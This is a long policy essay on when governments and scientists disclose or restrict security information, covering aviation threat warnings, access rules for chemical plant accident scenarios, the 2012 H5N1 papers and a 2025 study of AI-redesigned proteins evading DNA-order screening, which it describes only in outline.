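The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism concluded that the government should either tell only the people who need to know about a threat for intelligence or security work, or tell everyone, with "no middle ground". The commission also wanted far fewer officials to learn of threats. It recognised that some of them would know about a danger to their own relatives and be unable to mention it, but decided that this was part of the job.

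A partial warning can still save some people. If the Helsinki threat had been genuine, silence in Moscow would have treated everyone equally but left 2,000 more people in danger. However, officials who cannot privately warn their own families have a strong personal reason to argue for warning the public. A private warning removes that reason for the people with the most influence over the decision.

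The rule also allows officials to tell people who can stop an attack. A baggage screener who knows to look for a bomb hidden in a radio can protect everyone on the aircraft, while a diplomat who changes flights protects only themselves and may leave a seat for another passenger to take.

The commission suggested deciding when to tell the public by asking whether the threat was credible, whether travellers could reduce their risk, and whether security staff could be confident of stopping the attack. It imagined a known terrorist group planning to bomb one of an airline's flights from Madrid to New York during the next month, using plastic explosive hidden in an unknown object. Screeners would probably miss the bomb, and cancelling about fifty flights would be unreasonable. Passengers could easily choose another airline, so the government should tell them.

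More detail does not always strengthen the case for a public warning. The names and passport numbers of three suspects would help border guards but not most travellers. Passengers can easily avoid a threat to one flight on one day, but the airline can also easily deal with it by cancelling the flight.

Congress acted on the report within months by passing the *Aviation Security Improvement Act* (1990). The current provisions are in section 44905 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Information about threats to civil aviation*. The president must develop guidelines for giving public notice "in appropriate cases" and identify the officials who will decide each case, so there is no fixed list of threats that the public must hear about. Those officials must consider how specific and credible the threat is, whether the authorities can counter it, whether disclosure would expose intelligence sources,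 whether cancelling flights would be better, and whether passengers and crew could make themselves safer.

The statute requires the head of the Transportation Security Administration to cancel a flight if the authorities decide that they cannot adequately protect it. Officials may warn selected travellers only if the threat applies only to them, as a plot against one visiting delegation might. The agency must also minimise the number of people who know about threats, but not in a way that hinders public notice.

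The section comes close to Thompson's public rule for keeping secrets, since anyone can read the factors and argue about them. But it helps outsiders much less in a particular case, because it does not require officials to reveal afterwards that they considered a warning and decided against it. A traveller may never know there was a decision to challenge.

The State Department extended the principle beyond aviation under the name "no double standard". Its *Consular Information Program, Messages for U.S. Citizens, and the No Double Standard* (2012) applies the principle to important security threats generally, including crime. An embassy that tells its staff about a danger should generally give the same or similar information to private Americans who face the same danger. If the threat is to one company, the embassy may warn that company alone. Before warning its staff, an embassy normally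 has to ask Washington for approval and, at the same time, request permission to warn the public. It can skip this step only when immediate notice is critical and there is no time to ask.

Equal treatment can leave everyone worse informed. Suppose an embassy security officer hears a weak rumour about a restaurant. Under the policy, the officer can't advise only colleagues to eat elsewhere, and if Washington considers the rumour too weak for a public message, nobody gets a warning. Public messages also usually have to omit the names of hotels and restaurants, because attackers might switch targets. A private tip would have been more useful to the few colleagues who heard it.

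### Why frequent and vague alerts lose their force

The commission opposed publicising every threat. The FAA had counted 6,322 bomb threats against US aircraft from 1980 to 1989, and none led to an explosion or the discovery of a real bomb. Publicising them all would have encouraged more hoaxes and taught people to ignore warnings. It would also have been expensive. In December 1989, news of an anonymous threat to a Northwest Airlines flight from Paris to Detroit leaked to the Swedish press, and the airline let passengers rebook without penalty. Only a small fraction of the roughly 130 people with reservations took the flight, which arrived safely.

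The commission's answer was to publicise only credible threats. That excludes crank calls, but most alerts can still be wrong because attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one attack every 500 weeks, and that officials issue an alert before 90% of attacks and in 5% of the weeks without one. They would raise about 28 false alarms for every correct alert. Even if officials did their job well, the public would learn from experience that they can ignore alerts.

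The United States ran into this problem with the colour-coded Homeland Security Advisory System, introduced in March 2002. The scale had five levels, from green for a low risk of terrorist attack to red for a severe risk. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. It rose to orange several times, and the government used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. Officials would have faced heavy blame if they had lowered the level shortly before an attack, but they took very little personal risk by keeping it at yellow.

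Critics complained that people couldn't learn from a colour what might happen, where, or what to do about it. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some state and federal officials had learned of changes in the level from the news media. The public also had no good way to judge whether a change was justified. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, wrote in 2009 that colleagues had pressed him to raise the level just before the 2004 presidential election. He did not raise it, and he wrote that he had wondered whether politics was the reason for the pressure.

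The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colour-coded system in April 2011 and has no permanent alert level. The Department of Homeland Security can issue an "elevated" alert for a credible threat, or an "imminent" alert if the threat is also specific and about to happen. Each alert is supposed to have an expiry date and to describe the threat, the government's response and what people can do. The department can also send an alert only to the police or the affected industry. The expiry date is probably the best part of the design, because it makes having no alert the default and forces officials to justify extending one.

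The new threshold was so high that the department issued no alerts in more than four years. In December 2015 it added a "bulletin" for general trends, which brought back some of the old vagueness. The State Department still issues very broad warnings. A worldwide caution printed by the North Platte Post (2026) in March advised Americans everywhere to be more careful because groups supportive of Iran might attack US interests throughout the world. Such a broad warning is hard to use when planning a trip, although the caution also gave practical advice about airspace closures and local embassy alerts. When officials have credible but vague information, the alternative to a broad warning may be to say nothing.

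Vague warnings are a problem for professionals too. According to JURIST's *Declassified report on aviation security [9/11 Commission]* (2005), the commission's staff found that the FAA had at least 52 warnings and pieces of intelligence about al-Qaeda between April and 11 September 2001, but none was specific enough to prompt particular precautions.

### The duty to warn an intended victim

The US director of national intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 191 in July 2015. Under the directive, an intelligence agency with credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn that person or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The duty applies to foreigners as well as Americans, and to threats against places as well as people.

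The directive lets an agency waive the duty to warn if the intended victim already knows of the threat, if there is no reasonable way to deliver a warning, or if the victim is a terrorist or violent criminal. The agency can also stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger its staff, sources or operations. When in doubt, it should warn. It can leave out how it learned of the plot and even deliver the warning anonymously, so that the victim learns of the danger without the source being exposed.

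The public can read the directive but can't easily check whether agencies comply with it. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University sued for records that would show whether US agencies had known of a threat to him and warned him. The lawsuit produced policy documents, including a copy of the no-double-standard policy, the Knight Institute's *DOS Foreign Affairs Manual* (2015). But in 2021 a federal appeals court allowed the agencies to refuse to confirm or deny having any records about a threat to Khashoggi.

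An assessment such as Anthropic's virology trial can stay useful for months, so outsiders have time to check it before anyone decides how much to publish. Warnings like these may be worthless within a few days. The Finnish police needed up to five days to dismiss a threat that covered only fourteen, and if the FAA had waited for them, airlines could have gone without a warning for more than a third of that period. The sender of a warning therefore often has to act before knowing whether it is true, and should be ready to send a correction to the same people.

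An alert is also useful only to someone who can act on it. The 2026 public warning on encryption could help only people able to change how they protected their data, and a notice about an AI incident doesn't help a regulator who receives it too late to act.

Even the right recipient of a warning may not believe it. On 7 March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow publicly warned Americans to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for 48 hours because extremists had imminent plans to attack. The US government said it had also told the Russian authorities, under its duty to warn. On 19 March Vladimir Putin dismissed the Western warnings as blackmail. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall on the edge of Moscow.

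## Worst-case accident scenarios at American chemical plants

People who live beside a tank of chlorine gas face the same danger for years, whereas a bomb warning may be useful for only a week. They have time to learn about the danger and press the owner to store less chlorine. Since 1999, thousands of American plants have had to tell the government how far their worst accident would reach and how many people live within that distance. Congress originally wanted the public to have all of this information, but it restricted access within weeks of the first filings.

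### What the plants report

In 1990, six years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, Congress extended the Clean Air Act to cover chemical accidents. A plant with more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan covering its accident history, safety measures and accident scenarios. More than 15,000 plants had to do so by 2000, according to the EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000).

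For a toxic gas, the worst-case scenario assumes that the plant's largest vessel empties within ten minutes, in a light wind and stable air that keep the cloud concentrated. The plant may count a passive safeguard such as a containment wall, but not one that needs power or a person to work. The plant then calculates how far the cloud would travel before it stopped posing a risk of serious short-term harm. A circle with that radius is the "vulnerable zone", and the plant reports how many people live in it and whether it contains places such as schools and hospitals. Plants also describe less extreme accidents.

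A circle with a five-mile radius covers about 79 square miles. With 1,000 residents per square mile, the plant would report about 79,000 people. A real cloud would drift downwind and reach only some of them, and the figure doesn't account for how likely the accident is.

Even so, it lets people compare plants. Residents might find that an accident at their waterworks could expose 40,000 people to chlorine, while a similar one in the next county disinfects with bleach and has no scenario to report. They could then ask their own waterworks why it doesn't use bleach too. The EPA relied on this kind of pressure because it thought regulation alone would not guarantee safety.

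### The dispute over the internet

The EPA had plants file their plans electronically so that it could put them online. The FBI and other security agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search the scenarios anonymously for a target, so the EPA posted the plans without the scenarios. But the Freedom of Information Act still entitled anyone to an electronic copy of the full plans, which they could post themselves.

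In August 1999, Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which exempted the scenarios from freedom of information requests for a year. The act also required the president to assess the risks and benefits of publication and write a permanent rule. The president gave the job to the EPA and the Justice Department.

They concluded in their risk assessment that an attacker would most want the distance, the population and the list of nearby buildings. A skilled person could estimate these from public sources, but nobody had assembled them for the whole country in such a complete and searchable form.

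Supporters of publication pointed to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of plants' routine emissions. The EPA found that plants named in the press as the worst polluters had cut their emissions significantly more than others. Critics in industry attributed the cuts to economics, technology and other regulations. The worst polluters may also have had the most room to improve, but even plants with fairly low emissions cut more if they had received bad press, which partly answers that objection. However, the register covers pollution that happens every year, and managers may find it easier to ignore publicity about an accident that may never happen.

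Opponents of restriction also argued that accidents were doing real damage, while no terrorist had ever caused a chemical release at an American plant. The EPA and Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), a fact sheet on the rule, replied that one successful attack could do more harm than many accidents. The agencies added that attackers could use the data immediately, while public pressure would take time to make plants safer. They had too little data to estimate how many lives either policy would save, so they relied on judgement.

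The assessment cited two plots that police had stopped in the United States. In both, the suspects already knew the plant firsthand, so a national database would have helped them little. It would have been more useful to a stranger choosing among thousands of plants.

The agencies limited how many files one person could read. A resident usually needs the files of only a few local plants, while someone looking for the deadliest target in the country needs thousands. This seems better than reducing every file to a vague summary, although it does little to stop an attacker who has already chosen a plant.

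### Who can read the scenarios

The rule took effect on 4 August 2000, and its text in the Code of Federal Regulations has not changed since (*Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, 2000).

| Who | What they can see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | Full scenarios for any plant | Only for preventing, planning for or responding to accidents |
| State and local officials and emergency planners | Full scenarios for their own state, and for other states on request | The same |
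| Qualified researchers | Full scenarios, including plants' names | They may not pass on or publish the data |
| Anyone, at a federal reading room | Full scenarios for ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus local plants | Identity check and signature; handwritten notes only |
| Anyone, at a local office that offers access | Full scenarios for plants in the district or whose zones extend into it | Reading and handwritten notes only; no identity check required |
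| Anyone, online | Technical details such as wind speed and safety systems, and whether an address may lie in a vulnerable zone | None |

The official tier is broad enough to include volunteer firefighters and members of local emergency planning committees, which prepare each district for chemical accidents. The researcher tier is open to people from industry and public interest groups. Congress wanted a system for researchers within 180 days, by February 2000, but the agencies were still designing one that August.

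The rule requires at least 50 reading rooms. The government set up 55, according to a copy of an EPA notice on FR Tracker. At some of them, visitors must call at least three days ahead and name the plants they want to read about. To read about plants elsewhere in the country, visitors show photo identification and certify that they have not exceeded the monthly limit. The agencies expected the identity check itself to deter criminals.

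They chose ten because 82% of the counties with any such plants had no more than ten. That limit would have been too low for people in the most industrial counties, so the final rule did not count local plants toward it. Commenters had also proposed letting people see information only about plants in their own area, but the 1999 Act guarantees some access without geographical restriction, and a resident may want to compare a local plant with a similar one elsewhere.

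At the limit of ten files a month, one person would need 125 years to read the scenarios for about 15,000 plants. A campaign with 1,500 volunteers could read them all in a month and type up the notes. The agencies couldn't apply the limit to organisations, because the Act gives access to "any member of the public". They accepted the risk, reasoning that handwritten notes take a lot of work to compile and look less reliable than a government document.

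Officials and researchers who wilfully disclose scenarios without authority commit a separate offence for each plant, but the penalties don't apply to ordinary visitors. The Act rules out prison and caps total fines at $1 million a year for a person or organisation. The usual maximum fine for an individual is $5,000 per offence, so someone fined that amount for each plant would reach the cap after 200 plants and could release scenarios for the other 14,800 that year without a further fine. The cap would therefore do little to deter a leak of the whole database, though the fine for a single plant could still worry a volunteer on a planning committee.

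Officials may tell the public what a scenario contains, provided they don't hand over the restricted pages or the EPA's database. For example, a fire chief can announce at a meeting that a chemical cloud could travel four miles. Some commenters objected that the information is dangerous in any format. The agencies answered that Congress was worried about a national database, which would be hard to build from speeches at public meetings.

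Plants remain free to publish their own scenarios, and about 1,000 had done so by August 2000. The Act also required most plants to discuss a summary of their scenarios at a public meeting, though small businesses could post a notice instead. Each plant had to certify to the director of the FBI that it had held the meeting or posted the notice.

Outsiders could challenge the rule before it took effect. The agencies published both assessments, received 68 comments and held a hearing with nine speakers. They rejected a proposal to let qualified researchers test the reading-room plan against the full database, partly because the deadline was too close. Because the process was public, neighbours knew that the scenarios existed and what rules restricted access to them, which meets much of Thompson's test for democratic secrecy.

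### What followed

It is hard to establish how often people used the reading rooms. The sign-in sheets would show this, but the rooms may keep them for no more than three years. Visiting takes effort because the rooms are in federal buildings that normally open only in business hours, and a large state may have only one or two.

The agencies hoped that local offices would fill the gap, but many planning committees were inactive or had little money. A national organisation of fire officials strongly opposed giving fire departments the task. Several planners told the agencies that they had not requested the scenarios they were entitled to see because they feared prosecution. In the final rule, the agencies tried to reassure them that only knowing violations were criminal.

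Scenarios also cover only the chemicals on the EPA's list. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, detonated its store of ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The depot had filed a plan for its ammonia, but ammonium nitrate was not on the list, so better access to the depot's scenario would not have told the firefighters about it. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, found that the firefighters had not understood the danger of an explosion and that nobody had planned for a fire at the site.

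A separate federal law of 1986 requires companies to report their chemical stocks to state and local authorities. In 2014 neighbours of plants in Texas lost access to these inventories as well, when the state's attorney general, Greg Abbott, decided that the state could withhold them because of the risk of terrorism. He suggested that residents ask the companies directly.

Some plants did become safer, but publication of their scenarios is hard to credit for this. The Blue Plains wastewater works in Washington, D.C., replaced its chlorine gas with bleach within months of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its managers already knew their scenario, and fear of an attack was enough to make them act. In 2006 the Center for American Progress, a think tank, identified 284 facilities that had reduced the danger to their neighbours by changing chemicals, processes or locations, but a list of successes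 can't show how many would have changed without publication.

The number of accidents serious enough to report fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to EPA figures in Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. Access to the scenarios did not change in those years, so the decline is weak evidence about whether wider publication would help.

Congress had asked the Justice Department to study chemical plants' vulnerability to attack, with an interim report due in August 2000. The department delivered it in 2002 and kept it confidential. Center for Effective Government's *A Plan of Mismanagement of Information* notes that the report drew little reaction from Congress. The secrecy may have been justified, since the study examined security at individual plants, but it kept the public from knowing whether the government was fixing the weaknesses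 it had cited as a reason for restricting the scenarios.

### The public data tool and the new disclosure rules

In 2000, the agencies defended the restrictions by saying that the public could judge a plant's safety from the rest of its plan, which was already online. After the September 2001 attacks, the EPA took that material off its website too, so the public lost part of what it had accepted as a compromise.

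The EPA put much of the material back online on 1 March 2024 in its Risk Management Public Data Tool, which included a map and listed each plant's hazardous chemicals and accident history. The tool covered nearly 12,000 plants, according to EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*. The 2000 rule still barred the EPA from posting the distances and populations.

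EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024) also changed what plants themselves must disclose, partly to improve public access to chemical hazard information. Under the rule, people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant can ask it for such information. Jones Day's *The Future of EPA's Risk Management Program May Be Found in History* (2025) notes that this limit does not fully answer the first Trump administration's objection that the information could help terrorists select targets. An attacker might live or work nearby. The limit also excludes some people at risk, because some vulnerable zones extend well beyond six miles.

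Industry groups asked the second Trump administration to remove the data tool, and the EPA took it down on Friday 18 April 2025. The Lever reported the removal the following Monday in *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025). An EPA spokesperson said the agency was re-evaluating the tool. Lee Zeldin, the EPA's head, had already accused the previous administration of ignoring national security experts. Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the security argument overblown in Grist's *EPA Poised to Roll Back Rule*.

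The plants' locations are still public despite the removal of the official tool. Campaigners added a map to their own online tracker that shows how close the plants are to schools and hospitals, according to Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*. An attacker can use that map as easily as a parent can, so removing the official tool probably did little for security. But residents lost an official source that they could cite to a plant or a council.

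In February 2026 the EPA proposed to reverse much of the 2024 rule. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) explains that plants would no longer have to answer requests from the public. The EPA would restore the data tool without its map and allow searches only by county or plant name, so someone who lives near a county line could easily miss a plant on the other side. However, the proposal would also write into regulation what the tool must share. The EPA created the first version by a policy decision and could remove it quickly, but it would need a public rulemaking to repeal a regulation.

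EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) justifies the wider rollback partly by citing a lack of specific data showing that some requirements reduce accidents. The duty to answer requests could not have produced such data, because it has never applied. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) records that the agency issued a rule with public disclosure requirements in 2017 and paused key parts of it before most took effect. The agency then rescinded or changed some of the rule's measures in 2019 and restored many in 2024. The same web page, dated February 2026, still lists the reading rooms and the address checker as ways to get information, but not the data tool.

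EDGI (2026), a research network that monitors federal environmental data, told the EPA that removing the tool had made it harder for the public to comment on the proposal. The EPA (2026) gave people an extra month to respond, until 11 May, but did not restore the tool. In August the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Unless the EPA finalises them first, plants must start answering their neighbours' requests by 10 May 2027 (Mondaq, *RMP Rulemaking Redux*).

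## Dangerous biology papers in 2012 and 2025

The US government could open reading rooms for chemical accident files because an act of Congress governed them and every file concerned a US plant. It had neither advantage in December 2011, when it tried to restrict two scientific papers on bird flu. No law let officials stop the journals from printing the papers, and many of the people who needed the details worked abroad. The government dropped the plan after about three months, and both papers came out in 2012. In 2025 a Microsoft-led group withheld part of a paper on AI and biology and arranged in advance for other scientists to apply for the missing material.

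### The advice to publish without the key details

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that began infecting people in 1997 and rarely passes from one person to another. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for Congress, cites 604 confirmed human cases and 357 deaths by May 2012. Mild infections may have gone unnoticed, so the true death rate could be lower. Scientists did not know whether the virus could ever spread easily among mammals until two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that it could. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison each produced a modified virus that passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research.

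The NIH noticed the danger late. An NIH panel had asked for this kind of experiment in 2006. One of its members recalled in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that the possibility of misuse "didn't really surface". Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so other scientists knew them in outline before anyone proposed to restrict them. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

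The government then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises it on research that could be misused. On 12 October eight members received the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review. One of them was David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who later tested chatbots for AI companies. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let someone repeat the experiments. Approved scientists and health officials would get the full versions. The board had never recommended such a restriction. In 2005 it had supported full publication of work on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus.

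Officials announced the advice on 20 December. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the NIH promised a secure way to pass the details to "those with a legitimate need" and acknowledged that the journals were free to refuse. The Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, had no power over publishers and had already failed once to persuade a journal not to print a paper.

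A later NSABB report, *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), says the editors would consider cutting the details only if flu researchers and surveillance laboratories had some way to see them. Nobody had built such a channel, but *Science*'s editor said in the Los Angeles Times' *WHO on bird flu research* (2012) that the journal still intended to print a redacted version of Fouchier's paper in mid-March. On 20 January Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu scientists agreed to stop experiments of this kind for 60 days to allow time for discussion, but the pause lasted about a year.

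### Why nobody could build the channel in time

The officials first had to decide who qualified. Vaccine researchers wanted the details, and so did the laboratories that test samples from sick poultry and patients. Fouchier's group argued in a *Science* article, excerpted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012), that the authorities should respond more aggressively if such a laboratory found particular mutations in wild viruses. A laboratory in Jakarta reading a redacted paper would have learned that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but not which mutations to look for.

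The list of readers would have been long, because the World Health Organization (WHO) had 194 member states. If the channel had admitted only two people from each, and each reader had the 0.5% chance of leaking assumed in the earlier calculation, the chance of at least one leak among the 388 would have been about 86%. Gottron and Shea add that approved scientists would build on the restricted data and then want to publish their own results. Someone would have had to review those papers too.

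US export controls made it harder to share research selectively than to publish it. They exempt "fundamental research", meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. As Gottron and Shea explain, research loses the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. Passing restricted information to a foreign scientist can then require a licence, even if the scientist works in an American laboratory.

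On 7 March the Dutch health minister raised the possibility of using the Netherlands' own export rules to block full publication of Fouchier's study, according to Discover's *Bird Flu*. In early April Fouchier told a conference in London that he could not discuss the details because the Dutch controls still applied to him, although the American government had changed its mind by then. The Dutch government granted him a licence later that month.

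Freedom-of-information laws were another obstacle. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the board that such laws in other countries would prevent a quick selective release. A health ministry that received the full paper might have had to give a copy to anyone who asked. Congress had dealt with the same problem for the chemical scenarios by exempting them from the American law, but it could not change the law in Indonesia or Vietnam.

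Those countries also had a claim on the research, because flu scientists depend on samples from places where the virus circulates. Indonesia had stopped sending its samples abroad in 2007, complaining that foreign companies turned them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011, WHO's members agreed on a framework under which countries share viruses and receive some of the benefits. Restricting the papers could have forced a country that had supplied samples to apply to Washington to read what scientists had learned from them. On 30 December 2011, WHO warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine the framework.

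WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers, because public health needs were urgent and a channel for sharing the redacted details would take too long to set up. They wanted the papers published in full, after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the decision to the public.

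Some participants also argued that redaction would achieve little, since the methods were familiar and a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing parts. That argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that surveillance laboratories urgently needed the data. If experts could easily reconstruct the details, redaction would have done little to hinder their work, and it might still have hindered less skilled people.

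The group had a stake in the outcome. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that it included Fouchier, Kawaoka and the American institute that had paid for their work. Most of the others were academic flu researchers, but the group also included representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating, whose people would suffer first if surveillance missed a dangerous strain.

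### The reversal

The NIH asked the board to reconsider, and the board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Members had two hours to read the revised manuscripts in silence before questioning the scientists. They learned that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, a point that some had misunderstood. They also heard unpublished findings about the virus in the wild and received a classified security briefing.

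A member asked what had happened to the restricted channel. Officials replied that they had not found a workable one but were still exploring the idea. Scientific American reports that the board took this to mean that redaction was effectively no longer an option, and that it had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

All the members present voted to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought Fouchier's paper would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because the mutations it described did not appear to make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also expected the paper to help surveillance, and feared that withholding it would damage cooperation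 with other countries.

The six dissenters read the same manuscript and judged its data "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that surveillance was fast enough to make use of the mutations, and thought that watching for them might distract laboratories from more important ones.

The board's acting chair, Paul Keim, and several colleagues said after the vote that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data. That option wasn't available when they voted, so the twelve votes for full publication don't show that twelve experts considered it the best policy.

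Outsiders could read the board's reasons but could not check the classified briefing or the unpublished findings behind them. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, complained in a leaked letter that the presentations had been one-sided in favour of publication. *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, published by CIDRAP, the research centre Osterholm directed, reports that he thought the decision only postponed the problem until the next manuscript. The NIH rejected his criticism.

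Critics also questioned the board's independence, because the NIH had funded the experiments, managed the board and paid for some of its members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, admitted that the risk of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the work, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

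*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. *Nature*'s editors had commissioned their own assessment of the risks and announced that they would not redact key details or limit access to selected readers in future. *Science* instead supported an international system for giving access to people with a need to know.

No misuse of either paper is publicly known. That is weak evidence that publication was safe, since the board was worried about a rare event with enormous consequences. The more definite result was a new federal policy in March 2012 that required agencies to look for dangerous research among the projects they fund. The NIH reviewed 785 internal and outside projects and flagged ten, seven of them on influenza.

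### The protein-design paper of 2025

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for anything dangerous. *The Paraphrase Project*, by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, summarises work that he and his colleagues published in *Science* on 2 October 2025. They found that AI software could redesign proteins of concern so that the screening no longer caught them reliably, and that updating the screening software greatly improved detection.

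He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann described the weakness in an internal report dated 27 October 2023, while preparing for a workshop at the University of Washington. The Tech (2025) recounts that Greg McKelvey, then responsible for biosecurity at the White House's National Security Council, arrived at the workshop with the paper in his hand and advised them not to distribute it.

Only a small group at the workshop learned of the problem. The leaders of two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, also knew early on, because Horvitz and Wittmann had asked them to test their companies' screening. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* says the two researchers dealt directly with chief executives and chief scientists. Horvitz and Wittmann then brought in other manufacturers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, just as software researchers report a flaw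 to those who can fix it before telling the public.

The team worked discreetly on the fix for ten months, then sent it to DNA manufacturers around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The group was small enough to manage, since the industry's main consortium has just over 40 member companies, according to a presentation by Twist Bioscience. The public learned of the weakness in December 2024 from a preprint (a paper posted before journal review) by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The *Science* paper followed about 23 months after the internal report.

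The biosecurity board had suggested this order in its November 2012 report, writing that scientists might delay releasing a finding until countermeasures were available. For bird flu, that could have meant waiting years for vaccines and stockpiles, while a software update is much quicker.

After the fix, the team still had to decide how much to publish. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity bodies and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise. *Science* published the paper, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, controls access to the sensitive data and code.

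IBBIS holds the material in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Approved applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it.

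Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment that should fund the scheme permanently. If IBBIS can no longer run the scheme, another trusted organisation is to take over. IBBIS can release material once the danger has subsided.

Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. In 2012 the editors of *Science* had supported such a system in principle but had nowhere to send the restricted details.

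### How the later scheme dealt with the earlier obstacles

The Microsoft team had far more time than the American officials, who had 100 days between announcing their plan for the bird flu papers and the board's second meeting, while the journals waited to publish. Horvitz and Wittmann controlled their own timetable. IBBIS did not exist when they wrote their internal report. It started four months later, as *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records.

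The scheme also has a clear way of deciding who qualifies, which the officials of 2012 lacked. IBBIS considers each applicant individually and can give someone a data table they need without also giving them the most dangerous software. But asking for an affiliation favours people at well-known institutions. A capable scientist at a small laboratory in a poorer country may find it harder to look legitimate to a committee that has never heard of the laboratory.

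Two of the old obstacles hardly arose. The study took place on computers, so no country could demand the results in return for supplying virus samples. IBBIS is a private body, so freedom-of-information laws generally don't cover its files, although a public university that obtains the material might still receive a request for it. IBBIS's private status also means that outsiders can't use those laws to find out how it treats applicants.

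Export law could still cause trouble, because the American exemption covers research that scientists share broadly, and the upper tiers exist for material that the authors did not want to share that way. Whether IBBIS needs a licence to send a file abroad may depend on the file's contents and which country's rules apply.

The bird flu case would still have been hard for a body like IBBIS, because the two papers differed in who needed the missing details. The DNA manufacturers already had the fix when the protein-design paper came out, so most of them did not need to apply for access. With H5N1, the surveillance laboratories needed the data that the board wanted to remove. IBBIS would have had to vet hundreds of them quickly, possibly during an emergency, and each would have needed access to the most dangerous tier.

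Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published figures on how many people have applied for access, how many the committee has refused or how long decisions take. Those figures would show whether the scheme supports independent checking or mostly keeps the material secret. In July 2026 the twelve researchers who wrote the *Science* paper and one new colleague published a further study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Follow-up work by the original team is welcome, but it doesn't show that outside researchers can get access to the material.

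A private gatekeeper also raises a question of independence. One of the paper's authors, Tessa Alexanian, is technical lead at IBBIS, according to a Microsoft podcast about the project. A scientist who suspects that the fix works less well than the paper reports may therefore have to request the evidence from an organisation that employs one of its authors and has an endowment from the company that led the study. The expert committee may well be scrupulous, but the NIH faced the same complaint in 2012 about a board that published its vote count and whose members openly disagreed with one another.

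The scheme meets part of Dennis Thompson's test for acceptable secrecy, since everyone knows that the restricted material exists and roughly what it contains. Microsoft's description includes no date for reviewing the restrictions, no one outside IBBIS who could overrule its decisions and no appeal for rejected applicants. The US classification system has all three, at least on paper. IBBIS could add them and publish its refusal rate without revealing any biological details.

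### Proposals to grade biological data

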